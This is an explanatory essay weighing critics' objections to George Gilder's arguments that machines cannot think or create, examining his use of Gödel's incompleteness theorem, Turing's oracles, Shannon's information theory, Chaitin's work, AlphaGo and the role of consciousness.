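# Criticisms of George Gilder's arguments about AI, and his replies

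## What does Gilder claim about AI, and who has objected?

George Gilder, born in 1939, is an American writer and investor who became known for *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), a bestseller that argued for supply-side economics, the doctrine that low tax rates make an economy grow. In the late 1980s he turned to technology, and *Life After Television* (1990) forecast that networked computers would displace broadcasting. Around the same time he and Bruce Chapman founded the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that living things show evidence of design by an intelligence. The institute also runs a centre on artificial intelligence, the Walter Bradley Center, whose news site, Mind Matters, regularly publishes Gilder's views on AI.

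Gilder set out those views in two books. *Life After Google* (2018) is mainly about business. Gilder describes Google as a "system of the world" that rests on collecting everyone's data, and he expects a more secure and less centralised internet to replace it. His chapters on AI explain why he thinks Silicon Valley misunderstands its own science. *Gaming AI* (2020), a fifty-six-page book that the Discovery Institute published and has offered as a free download, concentrates on AI. It criticises the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. It also criticises the idea of the Singularity, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's name for a predicted time when machine intelligence outgrows and merges with our own. Gilder holds both claims in the book's subtitle, *Why AI Can't Think but Can Transform Jobs*.

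### Three claims

Critics often treat Gilder's position as a single thesis. It contains at least three:

1. Machines cannot think or create.
2. Superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field, is therefore impossible, and fear of it is misplaced.
3. Google's data-centred business will fail, and blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly, without a central owner) will replace it.

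Gilder made all of these claims about AI in one interview with the Hoover Institution (2018). He told the interviewer, Peter Robinson, that machines are "systems of gates, of dumb components" and know nothing. He said every machine needs an "oracle", meaning a human mind outside it. Robinson asked whether machines would merely never be smart enough to take over, or whether a takeover was impossible in principle. Gilder replied that it was impossible in principle. He said the technologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 2017 to warn of dangerous AI had forgotten the logician Kurt Gödel, whose incompleteness theorem he takes to count against them.

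A reader can accept one of Gilder's claims and reject another. In the same interview Gilder allowed that a calculator surpasses the human mind "in certain functions", and in a podcast conversation that appears in Mind Matters' *Why Is AI a Key Battleground in Philosophy and Religion?* (2020) he said that computers can obviously outperform any human being at Go. Someone could therefore accept that no machine thinks and still expect machines to beat people at one task after another until few tasks are left. Gilder needs a further argument to show that machines that cannot think are not dangerous. His forecast about Google is even less closely tied to his claim about thought, because Google's bankruptcy would not show whether machines can think. Arnold Kling, an economist who reviewed *Life After Google* for Econlib, observed that if human intelligence has elements computers cannot emulate,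 blockchain does nothing to bridge the gap.

### The six assumptions in *Gaming AI*

In the later book Gilder argues by listing what believers in AGI must, in his view, take for granted. A reviewer for the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, reads him as holding that AGI needs all six assumptions, so that the failure of any one would rule it out. In plain terms:

- Modelling: the brain is a computer, so a computer can stand in for it.
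- Big data: enough data will yield the answers.
- Binary reality: the symbols in a computer connect reliably with the things they stand for.
- Ergodicity: in the world, the same inputs always produce the same outputs.
- Locality: people respond only to physical forces acting directly on them.
- Digital time: time is objective and advances in discrete steps.

Gilder disputes the modelling assumption with evidence from neuroscience, and Mind Matters' *Maps Are Not Territories and Reality Needn’t Follow Our Rules* (2020) reproduces some of it. Biologists spent ten years mapping the roughly 300 neurons and 7,000 connections of a roundworm, but Anthony Stretton, who had studied such worms for four decades, told Gilder that the finished map did not explain how the worm's brain works. Gilder disputes binary reality by citing the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a sign refers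 to an object only through an "interpretant". Gilder argues that computers process signs and human minds have to supply the interpretant. In his view, Go misled people about this because a Go stone is both the symbol and the object, so there is nothing to interpret and a fast enough machine can win.

Kling and the other main reviewer of *Life After Google* were writing about the earlier book, and the Independent Institute's reviewer found the arguments "generally sound", so the case against Gilder's list of what AGI requires has to come from general considerations. AGI needs less of what is on the list than Gilder supposes. A process is ergodic, roughly, when its average over a long run matches the average over many parallel runs. A series of fair coin tosses is ergodic, yet nobody can predict the next toss. Gilder uses the term to describe determinism, which engineers who build learning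 systems do not assume. They use probability because the world is noisy. On locality, Mind Matters' *Do Time and Space Mean the Same Thing to Humans* (2020) quotes his explanation that minds would have to respond to local inputs "rather than to imagined or remembered outcomes". But AlphaGo, the Go program he discusses at length, chose its moves by searching through positions that had not yet arisen. Digital time also seems harmless unless thought depends on infinitely fine gradations of time, and Gilder says only that time *may* be continuous.

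Gilder's roundworm argument is better, but it counts only against trying to build a mind by copying a brain's wiring. It doesn't apply to AlphaGo, whose makers didn't copy a Go player's brain.

The last and most interesting item on the list is the gap between map and territory. Gilder is right that winning a game with complete and explicit rules proves little about a world without them. In 2020, a Mind Matters writer illustrated the gap with self-driving cars, noting that serious firms were working on cars that drive themselves within a mapped area ("Level 4") and not on cars that can go anywhere ("Level 5"). But a driverless Level 4 car already connects its symbols with real lorries and pedestrians, and no human interprets them as it drives. How far such connections can extend is an engineering question, so an impossibility proof cannot rest on it.

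### Who the critics are

*Creationism on the Blockchain*, a review of *Life After Google* from about 2022, is the fullest hostile treatment. Its author, David Gerard, is a technology writer and longstanding critic of bitcoin who describes his own politics as roughly the polar opposite of Gilder's. He credits Gilder with understanding technology far better than most popular science writers do, and with predicting in 1994 something very like the smartphone. But Gerard argues that Gilder should have known better, above all about what Gödel and the founders of computer science proved.

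Kling is more sympathetic. He enjoyed the book, recommends it, and agrees that data-driven methods may have limits, but he disagrees with Gilder about blockchain. The Independent Institute's reviewer, writing after December 2021, is more sympathetic still, sharing Gilder's conclusion that AGI may be impossible even in principle. But the reviewer complains that the "nail is rarely driven home", citing a passage in which Gilder appeals to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin for a "mathematics of creativity", says that computers lack creativity in that sense, and moves on without explaining why.

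Few if any AI researchers seem to have published criticism that mentions Gilder by name. *Gaming AI* did receive an academic review, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Human Jobs* (2021), from Lviv Polytechnic National University in Ukraine, but it focuses on the book's thesis about work. Specialists may have thought that books for general readers did not need an answer. The best technical objections come from people who were not writing about Gilder, such as the logician Torkel Franzén. Gerard quotes Franzén's book on the misuse of Gödel's theorem against Gilder.

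Gilder's oldest opponents on these questions are defenders of evolutionary biology, and their quarrel with him began before he had written either book.

### The quarrel over "Evolution and Me"

In July 2006 the conservative magazine *National Review* published *Evolution and Me* (Gilder, 2006), a long attack on Darwin that already contains most of Gilder's later case against AI. He wrote that the content of a computation is independent of its material substrate, so you could know everything about the silicon and still have no idea what the program was doing. He argued that DNA is likewise a carrier whose chemistry has no bearing on its message, just as the wooden rack does not dictate the words in a game of Scrabble. He concluded that the message must come from a mind: "Wherever there is information, there is a preceding intelligence." He cited Claude Shannon's theory of information, Gödel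 and Chaitin in support, and attacked what he called "the materialist superstition", materialism being the view that minds are wholly the product of physical processes. Twelve years later he used the same authorities and the same phrase against AI.

Biologists and their allies answered quickly. In *The Techno-Geek Speaks Greek*, a writer on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb objected that the chemistry of nucleic acids matters a great deal. RNA folds into loops that proteins must grip before a cell can regulate its genes, and the same sequence in another medium would not do this. The objection is correct about function but does not quite address Gilder's point about content. The writer conceded that the sequence determines the folds, and also reminded Gilder that bioinformatics studies genetic sequences on computers, which it could hardly do if nobody could copy the message off the molecule.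 The writer's stronger reply was that even if the medium and the message are independent, nothing follows about where the message came from.

Larry Arnhart, a political scientist who thinks conservatives should welcome Darwin, identified natural selection as the missing source of information. In *George Gilder's Intelligent Design Creationism* (2006), a post on his blog Darwinian Conservatism, he cited work by Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Travis Collier on how natural selection puts information into a genome. Random mutation produces variants, and the environment favours some over others. The survivors' genes then carry information about the environment that their ancestors' genes lacked, without any need for a mind to put it there.

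Gilder's essay responds to the computer models of evolution on which such work relies. He pointed out that a programmer wrote them and chose the "fitness function" that decides which variants survive, so the scientist's choices shape the result. But a fitness function only scores success. It no more contains the solution than the rules of chess contain a winning game, and the programmer may not know what the solution will look like. Gilder faced Arnhart at a debate in Washington in May 2007. The American Spectator's sympathetic account, *Darwinism at AEI* (2007), reports that he joked that Arnhart had found himself "a supply-side Darwinism", called the theory trivial if true, and repeated that DNA does not explain how information got into DNA. The Panda's Thumb's *Darwinism and conservatism* (2007) adds his remark that "emergence" is a popular way of saying "I have no clue". These remarks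 restate his position, and neither account shows him addressing the mechanism that Arnhart had described.

The essay's claim that content is independent of its substrate looks awkward for Gilder's later books, because believers in machine minds accept it and start from a similar idea. If what matters in a computation is its "architecture of ideas", and a computer could be built from beach sand or matchsticks, as Gilder stressed, then a reader will wonder why thought should run only on neurons. He can block the inference only by adding that a mind is not a computation, and nothing about DNA or silicon chips establishes that.

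He also wrote, on the basis of an argument about information, that the synthesis and folding of proteins "cannot even in principle be modeled on a computer". Within fifteen years, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold was predicting proteins' final shapes, which is the useful part of the problem, though arguably less than simulating every step by which they fold. In October 2021, the Independent Institute (2021) listed protein folding among the triumphs of artificial intelligence in its notice for an interview with Gilder about *Gaming AI*.

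### Is the case against AI religious?

Gerard's most serious charge is that Gilder "mixes in his religious beliefs as, literally, claims about mathematics". On this reading, the real thesis of *Life After Google* is that creativity requires a human consciousness that comes from God, and this thesis does not depend on the theorems.

A good deal of evidence supports the religious half of this. Gerard quotes Gilder as saying that science shows the universe to be a creation, the work of a higher consciousness that we have "found it convenient to call God" and that gives human creators the space to originate surprising things. Near the end of the book, Gilder calls the human mind "creative in the image of its creator". He had used similar wording in 2006, when he wrote that people have found it "convenient and inspirational" to call the summit of the hierarchy God. Gilder has never hidden these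 views. Crisis Magazine's *Cloud Computing*, which criticizes him from the religious side, quotes him as calling the act of creation "a religious act" in 1999. The article also finds hubris in a passage of his 1989 book *Microcosm* that, in its writer's view, comes close to praising man for trying to turn himself into God through technology.

Gilder would say that the science came first. In the 2006 essay he denied taking a religious stance, recalled that he was still a "mostly secular intellectual" when the primacy of information struck him, and said that the leading writers on intelligent design do not assume a supernatural designer. The Panda's Thumb writer replied that William Dembski, one of the two writers Gilder named, had argued for a supernatural designer many times. Gerard points to a leaked Discovery Institute strategy paper that promises a science "consonant with Christian and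 theistic convictions".

Gilder argues that machines cannot create because creation means adding information, information is surprise, and a machine's output is determined by its program and inputs and so contains no surprise. Neither these steps nor the six assumptions in *Gaming AI* mention God. But the same steps would rule out human creativity if the brain is itself a physical machine, and Gilder needs people to be exempt. He bases the exemption on his rejection of materialism and uses the higher consciousness to explain how people came by it. The Independent Institute's reviewer, who approves of the argument, identifies the same crux: AGI is possible if human minds are just a product of material forces and impossible if they are not. The second claim does not follow, since a machine might match what an immaterial mind can do without being one. Gerard is therefore right that Gilder presents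 as a mathematical result a claim that no theorem establishes, but Gerard overstates when he treats the whole argument as theology.

A religious motive would not make the conclusion false either, since people reach true beliefs for all sorts of reasons. If motive could refute an argument, Gerard's dislike of Gilder's politics would refute his own review. Theism is also only loosely linked to this view of machines. Roger Penrose, a physicist with no religious belief, has argued from Gödel's theorem that human understanding goes beyond computation. In 1950 Alan Turing answered the objection that only human beings have souls by asking why God should be unable to give one to a machine. Arnhart made much the same point to Gilder about evolution. Readers who know Gilder's sympathies have good reason to check his account of what Gödel and Shannon proved, but they would have to check it against the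 theorems themselves.

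## Do Gödel and Shannon show that machines cannot create?

Gilder spreads his mathematical case across both books and never sets it out as a proof. Mats Larsson, who reviewed *Gaming AI* for InvestingByTheBooks in 2021, gives the clearest summary of it. With the details that Gilder supplied in his Hoover Institution (2018) interview, the argument has five steps:

1. Gödel proved that every logical system depends on propositions it cannot prove.
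2. A computer is a logical system, so it needs an "oracle" outside it to program it and judge its results.
3. Shannon showed that information is surprise.
4. A machine is deterministic, so it cannot surprise anyone, and adding randomness only takes information away.
5. To create is to add information, so only minds create.

Gilder uses Gödel to argue that machines depend on minds, and Shannon to argue that machines add nothing of their own. Either claim could be false even if the other is true.

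### The theorem and its conditions

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it slightly in 1936. It covers every formal system that meets three conditions:

- The system is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- A computer program could list its axioms.
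- It contains enough arithmetic, roughly the addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

For any such system there is an arithmetical statement that the system can neither prove nor refute.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned claims about provability into claims about whole numbers. He then constructed a sentence, G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If the system did contain a proof of G, it would also contain a proof that this proof exists, and therefore a proof that G is false. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, so G is true.

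Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies only to systems that meet certain conditions. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, meaning that its axioms prove or disprove every statement in its language. Gilder ignores this when he tells the Hoover Institution that "any logical system whatsoever" depends on propositions it cannot prove. He adds that mathematics could not be "completely consistent", which Gödel did not show. If Gilder means only that reasoning has to start from axioms, he is repeating something the Greek geometers knew. Mind Matters' *George Gilder* (2018) excerpts a review by the science-fiction writer Tony Daniel, who overstates the result just as much by crediting Gödel with proving that nobody can build a "self-contained system of logic and math".

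Gerard also states the theorem loosely, as a choice between incompleteness and contradiction for anyone who builds mathematics out of logic. This leaves out two of the three conditions, although he warns that the theorem covers only very specific mathematical constructs. He writes that "you can't know which of the unproven statements are true." This is wrong for G, because anyone who knows that the system is consistent knows that G is true. The best-known attempt to use Gödel's theorem against machines starts from this fact.

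### Lucas, Penrose and the missing premise

To apply the theorem to AI, Gilder must also assume that an AI system is a formal system whose outputs are its theorems, and that people can see truths it cannot reach. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for the second assumption in 1961, and Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Suppose a formal system captured all the mathematics a person could ever prove. The person could construct that system's sentence G and see that G was true. The system could not prove G, so the person is not the system.

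Hilary Putnam had already identified the gap in 1960. The person sees that G is true *if the system is consistent*, but the system can prove that conditional too. To do better than the system, the person would have to know that it was consistent, and a system that captured everything a mathematician can do would be far too complicated for anyone to be sure. Experts misjudge much simpler systems, as Gottlob Frege did when he believed in the axioms he had chosen as a foundation for arithmetic, until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. Penrose offered a more elaborate argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), but few logicians accept it.

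Gödel claimed less than Lucas did. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. He favoured the first alternative but did not say that his theorem established it.

Torkel Franzén's objection, which Gerard quotes, is more basic. Human thought has no formally defined language, axioms or rules of inference, so "it makes no sense to speak of applying the incompleteness theorem to human thought". This rules out treating a mind as a formal system. The objection is weaker against Gilder's claim about computers, because a program does follow fixed rules and another program could list everything it would ever print. That claim has a different problem, which is that the theorems apply only to consistent systems. A large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes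 next, produces false statements and contradicts itself, so its outputs are not the theorems of a consistent system. Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that the theorems restrict only machines that never make mistakes, and that nobody should expect an intelligent machine to be infallible.

Even if an AI system reasoned only from one consistent set of axioms, it could still do a great deal of mathematics. It would miss some truths, but nearly every published theorem follows from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Incompleteness does not stop a program from finding proofs from these axioms, and in 2026 AI systems found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades.

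Gilder's reading also applies to people, not just machines. In the Hoover Institution interview, Robinson asked whether Gödel had shown that no human system of thought can do without some reality outside itself, and Gilder agreed. If he is right, people need an oracle as much as machines do.

### Two kinds of oracle

*Life After Google* credits Turing with showing that computers require oracles "to give them instructions and judge their outputs", a passage Rowland (2019) quotes with admiration in *Crossing the Great Divide*. Turing meant something else by "oracle". In 1936 he had proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the computation will ever stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite.

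In a 1939 paper, Turing asked what would follow if a machine could get answers to a question of this kind. He imagined a device that supplied them, "a kind of oracle as it were", and said nothing about its nature except that it could not be a machine. He showed that even with the oracle's help, the machine would face new questions it could not answer. Logicians still use imaginary oracles to rank unsolvable problems by difficulty.

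This oracle does not write programs or judge results, and every real computer runs without one. People are not oracles in Turing's sense either. Anyone can write a short program that checks even numbers from 4 upward and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, but mathematicians failed for more than 250 years to settle whether it would ever stop.

Like Gilder, *AI Evolves the Turing Machine*, a set of online notes, takes the oracle to be human intuition. The mistake is partly excusable, since Turing discusses mathematical intuition elsewhere in the paper, but he does so when describing how mathematicians choose new axioms, and he doesn't identify intuition with the oracle. People do build computers, program them and decide what to do with the results, but Gilder didn't need a theorem to show that, and it doesn't limit what a program can produce.

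### Information as surprise

Gilder said in 2018 that Google's people "really don't grasp information theory", a subject he called a central theme of the Discovery Institute, as Mind Matters' *George Gilder talks tech at World News Daily* (2018) records. Shannon founded that theory in 1948, and it does measure surprise. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a likely outcome carries little and a rare one carries a lot. The entropy of a source is the average over all its possible outcomes:

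H = −Σ p log₂ p

For a fair coin, heads and tails each carry 1 bit, so the entropy is 1 bit per toss. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits, and the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Gilder is partly right here, since someone who already knows exactly what a machine will print learns nothing from the printout.

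But the probabilities depend on what the receiver knows. A double-headed coin still surprises a gambler who thinks it is fair. When AlphaGo played its 37th move against Lee Sedol in 2016, it had calculated that a human player would choose that move about one time in 10,000. For spectators who expected human play, the move carried about 13 bits of information. Gilder told the Hoover Institution that a surprise from a machine is "a breakdown", and some commentators did at first take the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

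Turing's 1936 result implies that there is no general shortcut for predicting what a program will do, so even its programmer may have to run it and wait. Gilder cites Turing for the limits of computers, but the same theorem shows that a deterministic machine can be unpredictable. Ada Lovelace had remarked that Charles Babbage's proposed computer, the Analytical Engine, could not originate anything. Turing replied in 1950 that machines surprised him "with great frequency".

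A larger difficulty is that random noise carries the most information by Shannon's measure. In *Everything That Doesn't Compress*, beyondthresholds describes how Shannon had his wife Betty guess a novel letter by letter and used such experiments to estimate that English carries about one bit per character. Random typing with 26 letters and a space would have log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, per character, so gibberish would carry nearly five times as much information as a novel of the same length. Yet Gilder told the Hoover Institution that information is entropy and, a few sentences later, that "randomness is minus information", which cannot both be true of Shannon's measure.

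Gilder evidently means surprise that also carries meaning, but Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory. *The Bomb*, a biographical chapter on the 1948 paper, quotes Shannon's remark that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". In *Gaming AI*, Gilder calls the contributions of free human minds "high-entropy phenomena" that computer science can hardly measure, according to Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven’t Created True Thinking Machines* (2020). High entropy cannot be what makes those contributions valuable, because the noise from a broken radio also has high entropy.

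### A better version of Gilder's case

Some theorems are close to the one Gilder needs. One is that deterministic processing never raises entropy. The result of tossing two fair coins has an entropy of 2 bits. A program that reports only the number of heads will print 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so its output has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Entropy falls because the program gives the same output for heads–tails and tails–heads. It could rise only if one input could lead to several outputs, which is impossible in a deterministic program.

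The other theorem concerns algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. In Mind Matters' *3. Does Mt Rushmore contain no more information than Mt Fuji?* (2021), Robert Marks, an engineering professor and a colleague of Gilder's at the Discovery Institute, uses a 3D printer to explain the idea. The instructions for a bowling ball are short (a sphere with three holes), while those for a bust of Lincoln are long. A program and its input together are a recipe for the output, so the output can have hardly more algorithmic information than the two combined. The physicist Léon Brillouin similarly wrote in the 1950s that a computing machine creates no new information. An article on search algorithms quotes him, and a hostile reviewer on ScienceBlogs accused the article of dishonest spin but conceded that "technically, it's reasonable."

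But Brillouin goes on to say, in the same sentence, that the machine performs a very valuable transformation of known information. For example, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order of length, check each one and stop at the first proof of a given conjecture. Its only input is the conjecture, so the shortest proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has hardly more algorithmic information than the theorem's statement. Yet mathematicians needed over 350 years to find any proof. If creating means adding bits, Andrew Wiles, who proved the theorem, barely created anything either. Counting bits does not measure the labour of searching or the worth of the result, so the limit on added information does not rule out new proofs or new designs by machines.

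An AI system also doesn't work from its program alone. A language model learns from trillions of words of human writing, and it usually picks each next word partly at random. Marks objects that software generates only pseudo-random numbers from a fixed algorithm, but a computer can also take random bits from physical noise, and then its entropy can grow without limit. Gilder is right that noise by itself is useless, but noise combined with a test that rejects failures can produce things nobody had thought of. Gilder may say that people supply the test, but a proof checker doesn't contain the proofs, just as the fitness functions he criticised in 2006 didn't contain their solutions.

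John Walker, the founder of the software company Autodesk, recommended much of *Life After Google* in an October 2018 review on his site Fourmilab, but found "a lot of confused arguments" in its use of Gödel and Turing. Walker wrote that if thought turned out to depend on quantum effects that ordinary computers cannot reproduce, people would only have to wait for quantum computers. Gilder considers that possibility in *Gaming AI* without mentioning Walker. According to Mind Matters, he objects that quantum computers accumulate errors and that quantum theory gives a role to the observer, but neither objection concerns whether a machine's output can be new.

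### Chaitin's mathematics of creativity

Gregory Chaitin, one of the inventors of algorithmic information theory, used it to give a new proof of incompleteness. He showed that a formal system can prove how much algorithmic information any particular string contains only up to a limit, roughly the amount in the system's own axioms. Gilder concludes from Chaitin's work that "Gödel dictates a mathematics of creativity", and the Independent Institute fairly complains that he never explains the phrase. The likely source is Chaitin's *Proving Darwin* (2012), which Gerard quotes on "the math of creativity".

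Chaitin's organism in that book is a computer program that calculates a whole number, and a bigger number means a fitter organism. Mutations alter the program at random, and a mutant replaces its parent if it calculates a bigger number. Some mutants would run for ever, so Chaitin adds an oracle, in Turing's sense, to weed them out. He then compares how quickly different methods reach the best program of about *N* bits. Blind search takes on the order of 2ᴺ steps, while his evolving program takes between about N² and N³. Choosing the best mutation every time, which he calls "intelligent design", takes about N steps.

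So Gerard is wrong to describe the book as intelligent design advocacy. Chaitin uses "intelligent design" to mean a theoretical speed limit, and sets out to prove that random mutation comes respectably close to it. Marks and two others associated with the Discovery Institute published a critique in 2013 that traced the model's success to information in the oracle. Their criticism has some merit, because no organism has an oracle. But the model doesn't support Gilder's argument, since the oracle only determines whether a program stops, and every new idea in the model comes from randomness, which he says removes information.

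### Replies from Gilder's colleagues

Gilder does not seem to have answered any of these objections directly. He has since only restated his position, as in Mind Matters' *Gilder* (2023), which quotes him calling ChatGPT "not fundamentally creative". Two of his colleagues have argued about information and meaning with Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, but they were defending their own claims rather than his.

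Marks had written that everyone agrees a picture of Mount Rushmore contains more information than a picture of Mount Fuji. In September 2014 Shallit asked him for the calculation, and Shallit's *The Robert Marks Evasion* (2021) noted that seven years had passed without a response. Marks had by then addressed the question in Mind Matters' *Complexity Is Not Always a Bad Thing* (2020), but without figures. He called the answer obvious because he meant *meaningful* information, and compared a DVD of the film *Braveheart* with a DVD containing the same number of bytes of random noise. In the longer transcript that Mind Matters published in 2021, he added that Shannon's measure, and possibly the algorithmic one, would rate the two discs the same because neither measures meaning. That concession weakens Gilder's argument more than Marks's, since Gilder relies on Shannon.

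To measure meaning, Marks uses "algorithmic specified complexity", which he developed with William Dembski and Winston Ewert. It is the number of bits of Shannon information an object would carry if it had arisen by chance, minus the length of its shortest description in a given context. A black-and-white image of 1,000 pixels carries 1,000 bits if a coin toss set each pixel. If the image can be described in 100 bits, it scores 900, while random noise scores about zero.

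This separates pictures from noise, but the score depends on the chance process one assumes. A commenter under Shallit's post, apparently Shallit, gave salt crystals as a counterexample, because their atoms form a pattern that takes very few words to describe and no mind arranged them. A defender can answer that chemistry makes the pattern likely, so coin tossing was the wrong assumption. But then one must know what nature can do before using the score to infer design. If one assumes coin tossing anyway, a smiling face drawn by a computer scores as well as one drawn by hand. Elsberry and Shallit (2009) had already found serious errors in Dembski's related notion of "complex specified information".

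The other colleague, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, argued with Shallit over whether computation has any meaning of its own. Shallit's example was a program that adds up the infinite series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … and returns π²/6. *Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist, doesn't know how computers work* (Egnor 2020) argues that all the meaning belongs to the programmer and the user, just as the meaning of *Hamlet* belongs to Shakespeare and his readers, not to the printing press. Egnor may be right about who understands the answer, but the program can return a sum that neither its programmer nor its user knew, whereas a press prints only what someone has already written.

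## Does a machine need consciousness to be capable or dangerous?

Egnor's comparison with a printing press is one form of the argument that a computer has no mind of its own. Gilder relies on this argument as heavily as he does on mathematics, and he thinks it settles both what machines can do and whether anyone should fear them.

In *Life After Google*, as Gerard quotes it, he writes that "consciousness does not emerge from thought; it is the source of it". To be conscious is to have subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be you. Some enthusiasts for AI expect experience to appear once a machine's thinking becomes complex enough. Gilder replies that they have the order backwards, and that a machine without experience has nothing to think with, however fast it runs. From there he gets to reassurance roughly as follows:

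1. Thought comes from consciousness.
2. No machine is conscious.
3. So no machine can think.
4. So no machine can become superintelligent.
5. So nobody need fear one.

Gilder takes all of these steps, though he doesn't number them. In Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?*, a November 2020 podcast conversation, he says that people who call the mind a machine overlook that human beings are "creative and conscious". He also says that AI poses no threat to human minds.

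Gerard disputes the premise that no machine is conscious. AlphaGo casts doubt on the inference that a machine that cannot think cannot be superintelligent. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell reject the last step, that such a machine cannot be dangerous, and would reject it even if machines had no experiences.

Most of the difficulty comes from the meaning of "think." If thinking requires experience, then by definition an unconscious machine doesn't think. But superintelligence is defined only by performance, so Gilder needs a reason to believe that a machine without experience will also perform badly.

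### What AlphaGo lacks

Gilder draws that reason from Peirce's idea of the interpretant, which Gilder takes to be a person. Mind Matters explains that if you look into a full egg carton and think "12", you are the interpretant.

Gilder applies this to Go in a passage from *Gaming AI*, quoted in Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Think They Can Create True Thinking Machines* (2020). He writes that a player is physically only arranging small white and black stones, which get their significance from the player who interprets them. Without an interpretant, "There is no winning or losing. There is no game." On this view, AlphaGo did not know that it was playing.

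Even if that is right, AlphaGo still beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in 2017. One neural network, trained on about 30 million positions from human games, picked out plausible moves, and another estimated the chance of winning from any given position. A search procedure then played out thousands of continuations, used both networks to judge them, and chose the move that came out best. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

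The Independent Institute's reviewer, following Gilder, writes that only an interpretant can determine wins and losses, and that AlphaGo has no relation to them. This is hard to accept, because a short piece of code can count the territory on a finished board and name the winner, and AlphaGo improved by adjusting its networks based on such results. Its estimate of the chance of winning separated good arrangements of stones from bad ones, which Gilder says only an interpreter can do. AlphaGo presumably did this without any experience of wanting to win.

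Gilder's two remarks about Go are also in tension. He says that a machine can win because a Go stone stands for nothing beyond itself and so needs no interpretation, but he says that there is no winning without an interpreter. He could reconcile them by saying that the spectators are the interpreters, and that AlphaGo wins only because people treat what it does as a game, but then interpretation would not affect how well AlphaGo plays.

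Peirce is an awkward authority to cite here. He used "interpretant" to mean the effect a sign produces, not the person who reads it. In a 1908 letter he described it as an effect "upon a person", but said he had added those words as "a sop to Cerberus" because he despaired of making his broader conception understood. Elsewhere he wrote that thought need not be connected with a brain and that it appears in the work of bees and crystals. A follower of Peirce might well accept that AlphaGo's stones have interpretants inside the program.

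*Gaming AI* makes two further arguments for a gap between minds and machines. The first is that machine learning only looks in a "rearview mirror" and compounds the errors in its data, whereas many human minds check one another. This is a sensible warning about relying on a single system, but it doesn't describe AlphaGo Zero, which learned without records of human games, generating its own data by playing itself. The second is that the human player runs on twelve to fourteen watts, while the computer draws on Google's data centres. The comparison shows how remarkably efficient the brain is, but a machine can use far more energy than a person and still be more capable, as a crane is at lifting.

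### Gerard's two objections

Gerard says Gilder defines consciousness as whatever a machine cannot have, and then concludes that machines cannot have it. Gilder does write in *Life After Google*, "A machine by definition lacks consciousness." But just before that sentence he gives a criterion, writing that consciousness depends on faith, by which he means the ability to act without full knowledge, and so to surprise and be surprised.

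This partly answers the charge of circularity but weakens his position. A poker program acts without full knowledge every time it bets, because it cannot see the other players' cards, and AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee showed that a machine following rules can surprise people. Gilder must either admit that some machines meet his criterion or go back to excluding them by definition. The criterion also has little to do with experience, since a program could meet it without feeling anything.

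His most recent statement makes the premise even harder to defend. In *Freedom and the Future*, a review of a book by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, Gilder (2026) writes that physics, chemistry and biology have not given the "slightest insight" into the sources of consciousness or the nature of intelligence. If nobody knows where consciousness comes from, it is hard to justify the claim that a machine could never have it. Perhaps no machine is conscious, but Gilder cannot infer that from our ignorance about the source of consciousness.

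Gerard also complains that *Life After Google* confuses a hypothetical AI that has the general abilities of a human being with the statistical software that companies were selling as AI in 2018. He grants that *Gaming AI* confuses them "somewhat less".

Gilder still had the habit in November 2020. When Marks said on their podcast that talk of AGI had died down, Gilder replied that AI is "application specific" and that all computers ultimately are. This was a fair description of most AI products at the time, but it is nearly the opposite of the truth about computers in general, because Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can carry out any computation if someone gives it the right program. Gilder's defenders could say that an AGI would have to grow out of the statistical methods he criticises, so the limits of those methods matter. They do, but only as evidence of how far those particular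 methods will go, and Gilder wants to show more than that.

### How much depends on materialism?

The Independent Institute's reviewer rests the case mainly on rejecting materialism rather than on these limits, because optimists can always ask doubters to wait for more data or better designs. For the opposing view, the reviewer quotes the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that AGI must be possible in principle because human brains already do what it would do.

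Rejecting materialism is not enough to rule out AGI, though. The philosopher David Chalmers rejected it in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), arguing that experience is something over and above the physical facts, but he also argued there that a computer running the right program would be conscious. He could hold both views because he did not think that experience interferes with the physical causes of behaviour. To rule out AGI, Gilder needs an immaterial mind that does interfere, so that people do things no physical process could reproduce. Some neurons would then have to fire when physics and chemistry alone would not make them fire. No one has observed this, and Gilder cites no experiment that looks for it.

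A materialist can also deny that machines understand. The philosopher John Searle held that brains produce minds by ordinary biological processes and that running a program does not. The reviewer's crux therefore separates the two camps less cleanly than it seems to, and neither Searle's view nor Chalmers's limits what a machine can do.

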